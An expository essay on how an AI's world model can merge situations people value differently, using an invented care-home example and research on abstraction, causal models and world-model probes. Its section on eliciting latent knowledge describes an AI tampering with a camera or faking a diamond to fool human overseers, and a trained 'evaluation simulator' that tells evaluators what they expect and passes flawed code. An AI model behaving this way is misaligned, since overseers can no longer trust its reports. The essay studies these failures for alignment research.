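# Human value distinctions that an AI's world model merges away

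## World models, human concepts and utility functions

An agent uses a world model to represent situations and predict what will follow from its actions. People and many AI systems have world models, but these may divide the world up differently. For example, an AI's world model may treat a care-home resident who is content and one who is quiet because of a sedative as the same state, though a person values the two situations very differently. The AI then lacks a distinction it needs to pick actions that are good by the person's standards, and better predictions of the things it already represents will not supply it. This problem belongs to AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want. It also has roots in the older philosophical question of whether a translation always exists between two descriptions of the world.

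### What a world model keeps and leaves out

Researchers disagree on what counts as a world model. They use the term for models of how a system changes over time, video generators, learned simulators, and models that output actions together with predictions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model broadly as a learned representation of some aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. A large language model may contain a world model in this sense, since it learns to continue text that often describes events, actions and their consequences.

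Every world model leaves some details out. Zhu's example is a mathematical model of the atmosphere, which captures what is relevant to the weather forecast and drops the rest. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a world model as a compression of how the physical world moves from state to state, made with limited computation. According to the team, a good compression preserves the causal and physical information that reasoning and control require, and discards changes of viewpoint, lighting, texture and background clutter. Under both definitions, a model keeps the details that are useful. But usefulness depends on the task, and the task that shaped a model may have little to do with what the people around it care about.

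A world model's *ontology* is the set of states, objects and variables it uses to describe the world. The agent observes some of these variables directly, such as the reading on a thermometer, and has to infer others, which are called *latent variables*. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the example of a die with an unknown bias. Earlier rolls help predict later ones only because they are evidence about the bias, so someone who already knew the bias could not use them to improve their predictions.

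### Utilities, actions and causes

A *utility function* assigns a number to each state, higher for better. An agent rarely knows for certain which state its action will bring about, so it has to average. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of the utilities of the possible states, each weighted by the probability of that state if the agent takes the action:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(a)) × U(s)

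Here a is the action, s runs over the states, P is the probability from the world model, and U(s) is the utility of s. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the largest sum. The probabilities and utilities have to refer to the same list of states, because each state's probability is multiplied by its utility.

The "do" in the formula means that something is made to happen rather than just observed, a distinction that only a causal model can express. A *causal model* consists of variables, arrows from each cause to its direct effects, and a rule for each variable that gives its probabilities for any values of its direct causes. An *intervention* sets one variable from outside. It overrides that variable's rule and cuts the arrows into it, but leaves every other rule in place. A falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down by hand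 doesn't cause a storm, because no arrow runs from the needle to the weather. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes, within human thinking, between using correlations to guess what comes next and evaluating alternative actions before taking one. According to the Shanghai team, any useful world model must be able to predict the changes that interventions cause.

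### Why human values depend on the human's own model

A utility function needs inputs. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) argued that the inputs to human values are latent variables in the human's own world model. He argued for this largely by ruling out two other candidates, sense data and the complete physical state of the world.

People care about more than their own sense data. Someone who cares about other people wants them to be happy, and a smiling face can hide misery. People also care about strangers they will never meet or hear about. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and learns from the person's rankings. In some of these worlds, a genocide is under way in an obscure country. The person ranks such a world low if photographs of mass graves appear in the news, but otherwise doesn't notice the genocide and ranks the world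 about as high as the peaceful ones. The AI may then learn that the person objects to seeing mass graves in the news, and favour worlds where the killing stays hidden.

Physics doesn't seem to offer a firmer basis for defining human values, even though, as Wentworth grants, whatever a person cares about ultimately depends on what particles are doing. People had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and those who have heard of them still care about humans, trees and cars, and about molecules only indirectly. People also couldn't take in a complete microscopic description of the world in order to judge it.

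Wentworth argues that human values are about the things people infer from their senses and think in terms of. To make this claim exact, he replaces the human with an idealised agent that has a causal model in which most variables are latent. The agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its utility depends on the true values of the latent variables, whatever the agent believes about them. The agent never has to compute most of these values, because to compare two actions it only needs to work out how utility changes with the variables those actions affect. A stranger's happiness can therefore count in the utility function even if the agent never thinks about the stranger.

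Describing a person's values with a single utility function is a strong idealisation. Real people have inconsistent preferences and revise their concepts as they learn, so it's doubtful that any such function describes them. I don't think this weakens the argument much, because if merged distinctions are a problem even for a perfectly coherent agent, they will also be a problem for a less coherent one, in addition to its other difficulties.

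 Wentworth's agent has no inconsistencies to blame, and the problem below arises for it all the same.

An AI helping this agent would have its own world model, which would probably be more accurate but may not contain the variables on which the agent's utility depends. If the AI adopts the agent's model, it inherits the model's mistakes and predicts badly. If it keeps its own, the agent's utility function may have no inputs. So the AI needs a translation that matches each latent variable the agent cares about to some function of the variables in the AI's model. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, because from the inside a person's concepts seem to point at things in the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had already stated the translation problem formally for an agent that replaces its own ontology. Wentworth does not claim that translation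 always fails. Even an alien observer would discover the pattern that people call a tree, because examining one tree gives information about others, though the happiness of ghosts may correspond to nothing.

A translation is still needed even if the person ranks the AI's possible actions directly. The person would have to predict the consequences using a human world model, but people have neither the processing power nor accurate enough models to do this. They may also lack the concepts to represent some actions. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which a premodern thinker's world model could not represent.

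Wentworth and Lorell show that two agents' models can give the same probability to every observation the agents share and still have different latent variables. They trace the point to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a native speaker say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit in the grass. The word could mean a rabbit, a temporal stage of a rabbit or an undetached part of one, and all three meanings fit any evidence the speaker's behaviour provides (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, *Concept Alignment*, 2024).

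An observer who ignores a person's concepts can also misread the person's values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what somebody values from what they do. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building. She believes that all the buildings are locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she plans with an accurate map concludes that she prefers the restaurant. In simulated mazes like this, the standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference. A method that inferred the demonstrator's concepts and preferences together got the preference right, although the demonstrator reached the preferred goal in only one of three demonstrations. The judgements of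 100 human participants were much closer to the joint method's than to the standard method's. However, the mazes were tiny, and the machine already had the concept that the demonstrator lacked, which is easier than the reverse case, where an AI lacks one of the human's concepts.

### A care-home example

This example and its figures are invented. A care home uses an AI to predict falls. The AI's world model describes each resident as calm or agitated, and as in bed or in a chair, which makes four states. When the staff judge how a resident is doing, they use three states: content, sedated and agitated. They ignore whether the resident is in bed or in a chair, but unlike the AI, they distinguish contented residents from sedated ones. The table shows the AI's state for each combination of staff state and position.

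| Staff's state | Resident in bed | Resident in chair |
|---|---|---|
| Content | calm, in bed | calm, in chair |
| Sedated | calm, in bed | calm, in chair |
| Agitated | agitated, in bed | agitated, in chair |

A *cell* is a set of situations that a model treats as the same state. The AI's cell "calm, in bed" contains both contented and sedated residents. The AI's model *merges* these situations, meaning that it puts them in one cell while another model, here the staff's, keeps them apart. The difference between contented and sedated is a *value distinction*, a difference between situations that changes how good a human considers them. The *split* of a merged cell is the proportion of each kind of situation in it, such as four contented residents for every sedated one.

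One model *refines* another if it draws every distinction the other draws, that is, if any two situations that share a cell in the finer model also share a cell in the coarser one. If the AI also registered whether a calm resident was content or sedated, its model would refine the staff's, and anyone could recover the staff's three states by ignoring the furniture. The AI's actual model has more states than the staff's but does not draw this distinction, which matters most to the staff. The two models are therefore *cross-cutting*, meaning that each draws some distinction the other lacks, so neither refines the other.

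In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues give an example of cross-cutting concepts from the history of science. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist both use the word "motion", but the Aristotelian is trying to explain changes of quality and the Newtonian is trying to explain the mechanics of projectiles, so neither can state the other's claims by adding detail to their own.

The staff assign a utility of 10 to a resident being content, −10 to being sedated and −2 to being agitated, wherever the resident is. If a resident would stay agitated without intervention, the AI can choose between family visits, medication and doing nothing.

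| Action | Calm | Content, among the calm | Content overall | Sedated overall | Agitated | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family visits | 70% | 90% | 63% | 7% | 30% | 5.0 |
| Medication | 95% | 20% | 19% | 76% | 5% | −5.8 |
| Nothing | 0% | n/a | 0% | 0% | 100% | −2.0 |

For visits the sum is 0.63 × 10 + 0.07 × (−10) + 0.30 × (−2) = 5.0. For medication it is 0.19 × 10 + 0.76 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−2) = −5.8. By the staff's standards, visits are the best choice, and medication is worse than leaving the resident agitated, even though it produces calm more often than any other action. The AI's model contains the percentages for calm and agitated residents, but it doesn't divide the calm ones into content and sedated. In the home's past records, 80% of the calm residents were content, but that figure describes residents whom the staff found calm under the care of the time,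 not residents whom a new action makes calm.

Designers can respond to such a gap in three ways. They can add the distinction back, so that the AI's world model represents contented and sedated residents as separate states. They can leave the cell merged and have the AI remain uncertain about how it splits, and account for that uncertainty when it chooses actions. Or they can have the AI defer to humans, who can tell the two kinds of resident apart.

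## When a value can be computed from a model and when it cannot

A person's utility function can be computed from an AI's world model only if the model distinguishes between any two situations the person values differently.

### The factorisation test

Let f be the map that sends each situation to the AI's cell for it, and let U be the person's utility function. To compute the utility from the AI's model, someone needs a function g that takes a cell and returns the utility of whatever situation is in it:

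U(situation) = g(f(situation))

Such a g exists if and only if U assigns the same utility to all situations in the same cell.

To prove this, first suppose that g exists and take two situations in the same cell. Since g receives the same input for both, it returns the same number, so their utilities are equal. Conversely, suppose that U is constant on every cell. For each cell, let g return the utility that all its situations share. Then g gives the correct utility for every situation.

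The staff's utility function in the care home fails this test. The AI's map sends contented and sedated residents in bed to the same cell, "calm, in bed". A contented resident there has a utility of 10 and a sedated one has −10, so g would have to return both numbers for one input. The cell "calm, in chair" fails in the same way. The two agitated cells pass, since every resident in them has a utility of −2.

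Whether a merge does harm depends on both the utility function and the model. A manager who cared only about whether residents were agitated could compute every utility from the AI's four cells. But every merge fails for some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to one of the merged situations and 0 to the other. The AI's model therefore supports every utility function over the staff's three states only if it refines the staff's model.

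The test only settles whether g exists. In a large neural network, g may exist and still be very hard to find.

### How much a merge hides

A merge of two situations that differ slightly in utility does less damage than a merge of a very good one and a terrible one. To measure the damage, suppose that g must return a single number for a mixed cell, and score it by the average squared difference between that number and the true utilities. For any choice of g,

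average squared error = variance of U within the cell + (average of U within the cell − g)²

Only the second term depends on g, and it is zero when g equals the average utility within each cell. That average is therefore the best approximation, and the variance is the error that remains.

In the records, 80% of calm residents are content and 20% are sedated, so the average utility in the calm cell is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. Content residents are 4 points above this average and sedated residents are 16 below, so the variance is 0.8 × 4² + 0.2 × 16² = 64. If half the home's residents are calm, the average squared error across all residents is 32, because the agitated cells add nothing. The staff's utilities have a variance of 48 across the whole home, so the AI's cells account for only the remaining 16, or a third of the variation in how well residents are doing.

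For a cell with two kinds of situation, the variance is p(1 − p)d², where p is the share of one kind and d is the difference in utility between them. Rare situations can still make the variance large. If one situation in a thousand is 1,000 points worse than the rest of its cell, the variance is 999.

Squared error suits this problem because agents maximise expected utility. Replacing every utility in a cell by the cell's average leaves expected utility unchanged, as long as the split is the one that produced the average. Absolute error would instead favour the median, which is 10 for the calm cell, as if no calm resident were sedated. But the split in the care home changes with the AI's action:

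| Calm residents | Share content | Average utility | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In past records | 80% | 6 | 64 |
| After family visits | 90% | 8 | 36 |
| After medication | 20% | −6 | 64 |

An AI that scored every calm resident at 6 would overrate the medicated ones by 12 points on average, and its average squared error on them would be 64 + 12² = 208. Averages from past records rank actions reliably when the AI's actions don't change the share of calm residents who are medicated, but here they do.

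### Good prediction does not guarantee good values

In reinforcement learning, agents learn from rewards, which are numbers they receive as they act. Researchers have long studied which states an agent can merge without losing reward, but their results do not necessarily show that a merge is harmless whenever it preserves good predictions.

Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, defines a *state abstraction* as a function from the environment's states to abstract states, the same kind of map as f. A model over the abstract states averages the rewards and transition probabilities of the states in each cell, using weights that add up to one. These weights correspond to the split. In Abel's example, an agent is in a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. The agent's sideways position doesn't affect how to reach the exit, so a model can merge all positions equally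 far along the hallway.

The classic criterion for a lossless merge is *bisimulation*. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it, two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and leads to each cell with the same probability. If these match only approximately, the agent may lose some reward. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, bound the loss for an agent that acts for H steps and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step:

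lost reward ≤ H × η_R + ½ × H² × η_P

Here η_R is the largest difference in reward between two states in the same cell, given the same action. To get η_P, add up the absolute differences in two such states' probabilities of moving to each cell next, and take the largest total for any pair and action. A mismatch in rewards can reduce the agent's reward at every step. A mismatch in transitions can affect all the rewards that follow, so the resulting loss grows with the square of H. Kandemir and Çelikok also show that the bound is tight up to a constant factor.

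A similar bound holds for agents that act indefinitely and discount the reward at each later step by another factor of γ, where γ is below 1. According to *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward mismatch of at most ε per step adds at most ε/(1 − γ) to the error in the predicted total. With γ = 0.9, that limit is 10ε. A transition mismatch adds an error at each step in proportion to the largest total reward that could follow, and these errors also accumulate.

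Each of these guarantees applies to one particular reward. Suppose the care-home AI's reward is for preventing falls, and that contented and sedated residents are equally likely to fall and equally likely to move to each of the AI's cells, whatever the staff do. Then both mismatches are zero, and the AI loses no reward by merging the two kinds of resident. In reality, sedatives make falls more likely, so keeping the distinction would help a model predict falls.

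If the reward is instead the staff's utility, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, contented residents score 1, agitated residents 0.4 and sedated residents 0. The transition probabilities and the accuracy of the AI's predictions are the same as before, but η_R is now 1, so the bound rises from 0 to H. No agent can collect more than H in H steps anyway, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

Other criteria for merging states also depend on the reward. Abel lists one that merges states with the same best action and the same optimal value, meaning the most reward an agent can expect from that state on. This loses nothing for the reward that defines them, but it can lose information that matters for another. In the hallway, a person might also care about keeping the agent away from wet paint on the left-hand wall. The agent's sideways position would then matter, and the merged model could not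 represent it.

Some of this theory allows goals to change. Kandemir and Çelikok consider an adversary that sees the agent's data and then picks a new goal before each episode. But every goal in their setting is a function of the agent's cells and actions, so it passes the factorisation test by construction and cannot depend on a difference within a cell.

A model can also predict accurately and still have bad cells. Kandemir and Çelikok study an agent that chooses its cells by how well it can predict its own labels for what comes next. They prove that in some environments, such an agent keeps a coarse model that merges states with different best actions. The coarse model predicts its own labels well, and the agent never collects data that contradict the model while using it. The agent's total loss then grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

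### Merging causes

Researchers who study causal models have a test for when a merge is acceptable. A *causal abstraction* is a map from a detailed causal model to a coarser one that preserves the effects of interventions. According to Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, intervening in the detailed model and then translating the outcome into coarse terms should give the same result as translating the intervention first and then carrying it out in the coarse model.

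The routes can agree only if a coarse intervention has a definite effect. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) illustrates this with a climate model in which one coarse variable summarises wind speeds across the equatorial Pacific and another summarises sea surface temperatures. Many wind patterns give the same value of the wind variable. Setting the variable to that value should have the same effect on the temperature variable whichever of those patterns produces it.

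Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call this requirement the *Abstract Invariance Condition*. In words, a coarse model may not merge two values that have different downstream effects. More formally, let τ be the map from detailed states to coarse ones, and take any two detailed states v₁ and v₂ with τ(v₁) = τ(v₂). Under any background conditions u, and for every variable i in the coarse model,

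τᵢ(fᵢ(v₁, u)) = τᵢ(fᵢ(v₂, u))

where fᵢ is the detailed model's rule for whatever makes up variable i, and τᵢ translates the result into a coarse value. In other words, two merged states must produce the same coarse results.

Xia and Bareinboim's example of a violation is total cholesterol. A nutritionist has data on two types of cholesterol, HDL and LDL, and wants to add them together and study the effect of the total on heart disease. Xia and Bareinboim assume that HDL lowers the rate of heart disease and LDL raises it. A patient with an HDL of 40 and an LDL of 160 then has a higher risk than one with an HDL of 80 and an LDL of 120, though both have a total of 200. Setting a patient's total to 200 therefore has no single effect on heart disease. Neither does raising the total by 20, which increases the risk if the extra cholesterol is LDL and reduces it if the extra is HDL. Doctors dispute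 whether raising HDL protects the heart, but the example holds as long as the two types have different effects.

In another example, an insurance customer can have one of two cheap plans or an expensive one. Claims succeed 90% of the time under the first cheap plan and 10% of the time under the second. If an analyst merges these two plans into "cheap", the effect of giving someone a cheap plan becomes ambiguous and depends on who sells it. In the example, four-fifths of one company's cheap plans are the first kind, compared with one-fifth of another's, so a claim on a cheap plan succeeds 74% of the time with the first company and 26% with the second.

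According to Xia and Bareinboim, analysts usually assume that the Abstract Invariance Condition holds because checking it requires the true causal model, which they rarely have. Xia and Bareinboim's alternative, the projected abstraction, treats a coarse value as a probability distribution over the detailed values it merges.

### How a merge can pass the causal test and fail for value

The Abstract Invariance Condition covers only effects on variables that the coarse model keeps. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) builds coarse models by grouping variables into clusters and then merging values within each cluster, and it drops any variable left out of the clusters. Merged values can therefore have very different effects on a dropped variable without violating the condition.

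One example is a study of how restaurant meals affect body mass index. The data include the grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein in each dish, but a food scientist argues that only calories matter for body mass. The coarse model replaces the three quantities with calories, computed as 4 × carbohydrate + 9 × fat + 4 × protein. If the scientist is right, the merge satisfies the condition that any two dishes with the same calories have the same effect on body mass. But 90 grams of carbohydrate and 40 grams of fat both come to 360 calories, and a diabetic diner has good reason to care about the difference because of its effect on blood sugar. The condition doesn't cover that effect, since blood sugar isn't in the model.

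Suppose again that contented and sedated residents in the care home have the same chances of falling, of becoming agitated and of moving between bed and chair. Merging them then satisfies the Abstract Invariance Condition for every variable in the AI's model, and the AI can correctly predict the effect of any intervention on those variables. If a designer adds the staff's utility to the model as a variable, the condition fails, because for that variable it is the same as the factorisation test, which requires merged residents to have the same utility.

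This makes the causal test a weak safeguard when the designers don't know which distinctions people care about. The designers could add a utility variable only if they could already measure utility, or at least the things it depends on.

The choice of interventions can also hide a merge. Beckers and Halpern describe an election in which a coarse model replaces 99 individual voters with the vote totals of three groups. The model works if the only interventions are running or withdrawing advertisements that affect everyone in a group alike, but it has no clear counterpart for changing one person's vote. A model that is adequate for the actions its designers considered may therefore be inadequate for other actions.

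### Uncertainty about a distinction

Merging two states is different from being uncertain which one holds. A second care-home AI might have a world model with separate states for contented and sedated residents, but sensors that can't always tell them apart. It might give a calm resident an 80% probability of being contented and a 20% probability of being sedated. The staff's utility function works with this model because each state has a single utility. The expected utility of the resident's condition is 6.

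That equals the average for the merged cell, but the second AI can revise it. If the resident's chart shows a sedative given that morning, the AI might raise the probability of sedation to 90%, which would lower the expected utility to −8. Before giving any medication, it can also predict that most residents who become calm after medication will be sedated, and count this against medicating.

The first AI can do neither. The chart affects its predictions only if it helps to predict whether the resident will be calm or agitated, or in bed or in a chair. More data of the same kind would reduce the second AI's uncertainty but wouldn't give the first AI the missing states. An AI can therefore be very confident, and correct, about which cell a resident is in, even if that cell merges states that differ in important ways.

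### Information that a model contains but does not report

An AI's model may also draw a distinction that its answers fail to reveal. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced this problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the building's camera will show after different sequences of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to humans. Some sequences look good only because they swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI's model has to represent the swap or the tampering somehow, but the humans see only the video.

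Christiano and colleagues consider training a *reporter*, a part added to the AI to answer questions using the predictor's internal computations. Humans train it on cases they understand well enough to label. They hope to get a *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's representation of what is happening into human concepts. But they could get a *human simulator*, which answers with whatever a human would conclude from the video. The two give the same answers wherever the humans are right, but differ when tampering fools the humans, which is when an honest answer matters most.

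Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this worry into a theorem. In their setting, an agent answers questions about the values of variables, and an answer is *honest* if it is the most probable value according to the agent's own model. During training, an evaluator rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess. An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess, whatever its own model implies. The theorem has two main premises:

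- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training conditions, but makes some in at least one other set of conditions.
- The training method is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in the training conditions.

Under these premises, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent, because rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator favour the same behaviour throughout training. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, the AI might learn to predict what the engineer would think, and then approve code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

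A second, stronger theorem covers evaluators that make predictable mistakes during training. With such evaluators, every agent that performs optimally under all changes in conditions is an evaluation simulator. The theorem holds for almost all environments of a restricted kind, in which the agent makes a single decision that affects only its reward, and the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities.

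The first theorem shows that training may go wrong, but gives no probability that it will. The result also depends heavily on the indifference premise. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and developers might find one that favours honest agents, or use evidence from inside the model as well as its answers. The theorem rules out certainty only for methods that rely on behaviour alone and have no such preference, which is a narrower limit than the paper's title suggests.

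More important for merged distinctions, Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the environment, and that questions refer to those variables unambiguously. They acknowledge that this excludes mismatches between ontologies, and that it may be hard even to define an honest answer about a variable that has no counterpart in the agent's model.

Christiano and colleagues' direct translator depends on a similar assumption, that each variable in the human's model is a function of variables in the predictor's. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, a simple calculation gives the diamond's location. The factorisation test shows that no such function exists for a variable whose values the predictor merges. If the care-home staff ask the first AI whether a calm resident is sedated, its world model contains no answer for a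 reporter to translate. A human simulator is still possible, since it needs only the observations and a model of how the staff judge them, but it would repeat the staff's mistakes.

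## Why trained models merge states, and the experiments that show it

Training determines which situations a neural network's world model groups into the same cell. It adjusts the network until its outputs score well on an objective, such as predicting the next word of a text. A distinction between situations raises the score only if it improves the outputs, and a network of limited size can't keep every distinction. Two situations that call for the same output can therefore end up in one cell, even if people value them very differently.

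### Why training favours merging

In the care home's records, 20% of calm residents are sedated. Suppose a sedated resident falls on 6% of days and a contented one on 4%. A model that merges the two groups would predict a 4.4% chance of a fall for every calm resident, which is correct on average. The usual training penalty for a predictor is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Telling the two groups apart would lower the average penalty for calm residents by only about 0.4%. The staff value the same distinction at 20 points of utility, the full range of their scale, but the training objective doesn't include their utilities.

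A large enough model with enough data might still learn the distinction because of that 0.4%, but a smaller model will score better if it uses its capacity for distinctions that improve its predictions more.

In reinforcement learning, designers sometimes merge states on purpose. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that an agent with limited capacity should learn only what it needs for planning. Many planning methods repeat one calculation, the *Bellman update*. It takes a function v that assigns a number to each state, and a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, and computes

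(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ × v(S′)]

Here A is the action that the policy chooses in state s, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose the care-home AI plans to prevent falls, and every function it uses in planning assigns the same value to contented and sedated residents. A model could then predict that medication leaves residents content, when it actually sedates them, and still be value equivalent to the true model. The false prediction wouldn't change any update, so the plan would be the same.

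Adding policies or functions to the sets rules out more models. If the sets contain all policies and all functions, only the true model remains. But Grimm and colleagues show that a short list of functions may leave much of the model undetermined. With S states, A actions and known rewards, a model's transition probabilities have (S − 1) × S × A degrees of freedom. Requiring correct updates for m independent policies and k independent functions leaves at most S × (S × A − m × k). For 100 states, four actions, four policies and ten functions, up to 36,000 of the original 39,600 degrees of freedom remain.

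Grimm and colleagues restricted the capacity of agents' models in small test environments. Agents that planned with value-equivalent models did better than agents whose models had learned to predict every transition, especially when capacity was tightest. Grimm and colleagues also interpret several successful systems, including the game-playing program MuZero, as applications of the principle. The follow-up *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes how such models can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. This helps if the designers have included every function that matters, but they may have left out a person's utility function.

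### Good next-step prediction with a poor map

A model that predicts sequences has a broader objective than one built for a single reward. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved that, in worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules, a model that always gets the set of legal next steps exactly right also gets every longer sequence right. Such a model can't merge states that lead to different futures. But a model that is almost always right about the next steps may contain no information about the state.

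Their example is a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that ignores the game so far and picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full. Most pairs of boards in this game allow the same moves for many turns, so testing one move at a time seldom distinguishes them.

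Vafa and colleagues therefore designed two measures that look further ahead. *Sequence distinction* compares two different states. The researchers list the shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but illegal from the second, and measure the share that the model accepts after the first and rejects after the second. They call this share *recall*, and a low value means that the model merges the states. *Sequence compression* tests whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes to the same state. A low value means that the model treats that state as two different ones.

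The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, on directions for trips through Manhattan. They also tested two existing transformers trained on Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's discs.

| Training data | Distinction recall | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.24 | 0.05 |
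| Manhattan, random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Nearly 100% of the next turns that the Manhattan models predicted were legal. But the models trained on shortest routes merged many places and treated many single places as several, so the places they distinguished did not match those on the real street map. This made them fragile. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the model trained on exact shortest routes produced valid journeys 69% of the time, down from 99%. The model trained on random walks still completed 74% of its journeys with three-quarters of the turns replaced.

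The Othello results show that merging isn't inevitable. The two models have the same task, and both do well on tests of single legal moves, but the one trained on synthetic games separates boards almost perfectly. Championship players avoid most legal moves, so their games probably teach a model less about what those moves would do. An AI that learns from the records of a well-run institution might have the same gap, because those records contain few of the situations its staff avoid.

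Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to eight language models, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when the clues left several arrangements possible, it recognised only 56% of the statements that should have distinguished one set of possibilities from another, and no model exceeded 57%.

### The inductive bias probe

The 2024 measures test a model on the task it learned. The follow-up *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests how a model generalises to new tasks. Every learning system has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to generalise from a few examples in some ways rather than others. A network that has learned to represent Othello boards should treat two game openings alike if they lead to the same board.

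To test this, the researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled examples, meaning that they continued its training on this new task, and had it predict the labels of other openings. They did this for 100 random labellings, starting each time from the same network, and computed two scores:

- The score for *respecting state* measures how consistently the network gives the same prediction for two openings that lead to the same board.
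- The score for *distinguishing state* measures how consistently it gives unrelated predictions for openings that lead to different boards.

Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network could score well just by recognising the same moves in a different order, so the researchers built the test from 210 ten-move openings that are all reorderings of one another.

They tested five architectures: a recurrent neural network (RNN), an LSTM, a transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2. For each, they compared a network trained to predict moves in Othello games with an untrained one that started the labelling task from random settings. Each pair of figures in the table gives the untrained network's result first, then the trained network's. The last two columns split the trained network's distinguishing score by whether the two boards have the same legal next moves.

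| Architecture | Respecting state | Distinguishing state | Same legal moves | Different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

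Training on moves lowered the distinguishing score in all five architectures, even though the trained networks predicted moves very well. Their top choice was legal about 90% of the time according to the paper's main text, and 99.2% to 99.9% of the time according to its appendix.

The drop is weaker evidence of merging than it looks, because a network that doesn't respect state can easily get a high distinguishing score. The untrained RNN scored 0.990 for distinguishing boards but only 0.228 for respecting them. Its predictions varied so erratically from one opening to the next that they differed whether or not the openings led to the same board. Training that makes such a network more consistent can lower its distinguishing score even if the network keeps every distinction it previously drew. The transformer gives the cleanest comparison, because its respecting score barely changed while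 its distinguishing score fell by 0.219.

Training can also raise the distinguishing score. Vafa and colleagues ran the same test on a simpler world, in which an agent moves left and right along a line of five positions. In that world, training raised the score in four of the five architectures and lowered it only in the transformer, from 0.742 to 0.677.

### Boards with the same legal moves

The last two columns of the table test one explanation, that a network rewarded only for predicting legal moves might group together boards that allow the same moves. In all five architectures, the distinguishing score was lower for such boards than for boards with different legal moves, and Vafa and colleagues report that every gap is statistically significant. The five-position world showed the same pattern. The transformer scored 0.626 there for positions with the same legal moves and 0.710 for the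 others.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The predicted board often had discs of the wrong colour, but it frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true board. The networks recovered enough of the board for the task they had learned, as the argument from limited capacity predicts.

This explanation accounts for only part of the low scores. For every architecture, the overall distinguishing score is almost identical to the score for boards with different legal moves, so pairs with the same legal moves must have been rare in the sample. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from boards that the networks should have kept apart, because their legal moves differ. The merging is also partial, since boards with the same legal moves scored around 0.5 and a complete merge would score 0.

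The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. When the number of examples increased from 10 to 500, the trained transformer's distinguishing score rose from 0.363 to 0.853 and its respecting score fell from 0.862 to 0.578. The probe therefore gives no single figure for how much a network merges states. It also compares the network only with a world model that the researchers specify in advance, so it can't show what cells the network uses instead.

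### Absent and unused distinctions

A low distinguishing score can have two causes. A distinction is *absent* from a model if nothing in its internal state separates the two kinds of situation. It is *unused* if the internal state separates them but the model's outputs, or its generalisations to a new task, don't depend on the difference. Only an absent distinction makes the utility function of people who value it fail the factorisation test.

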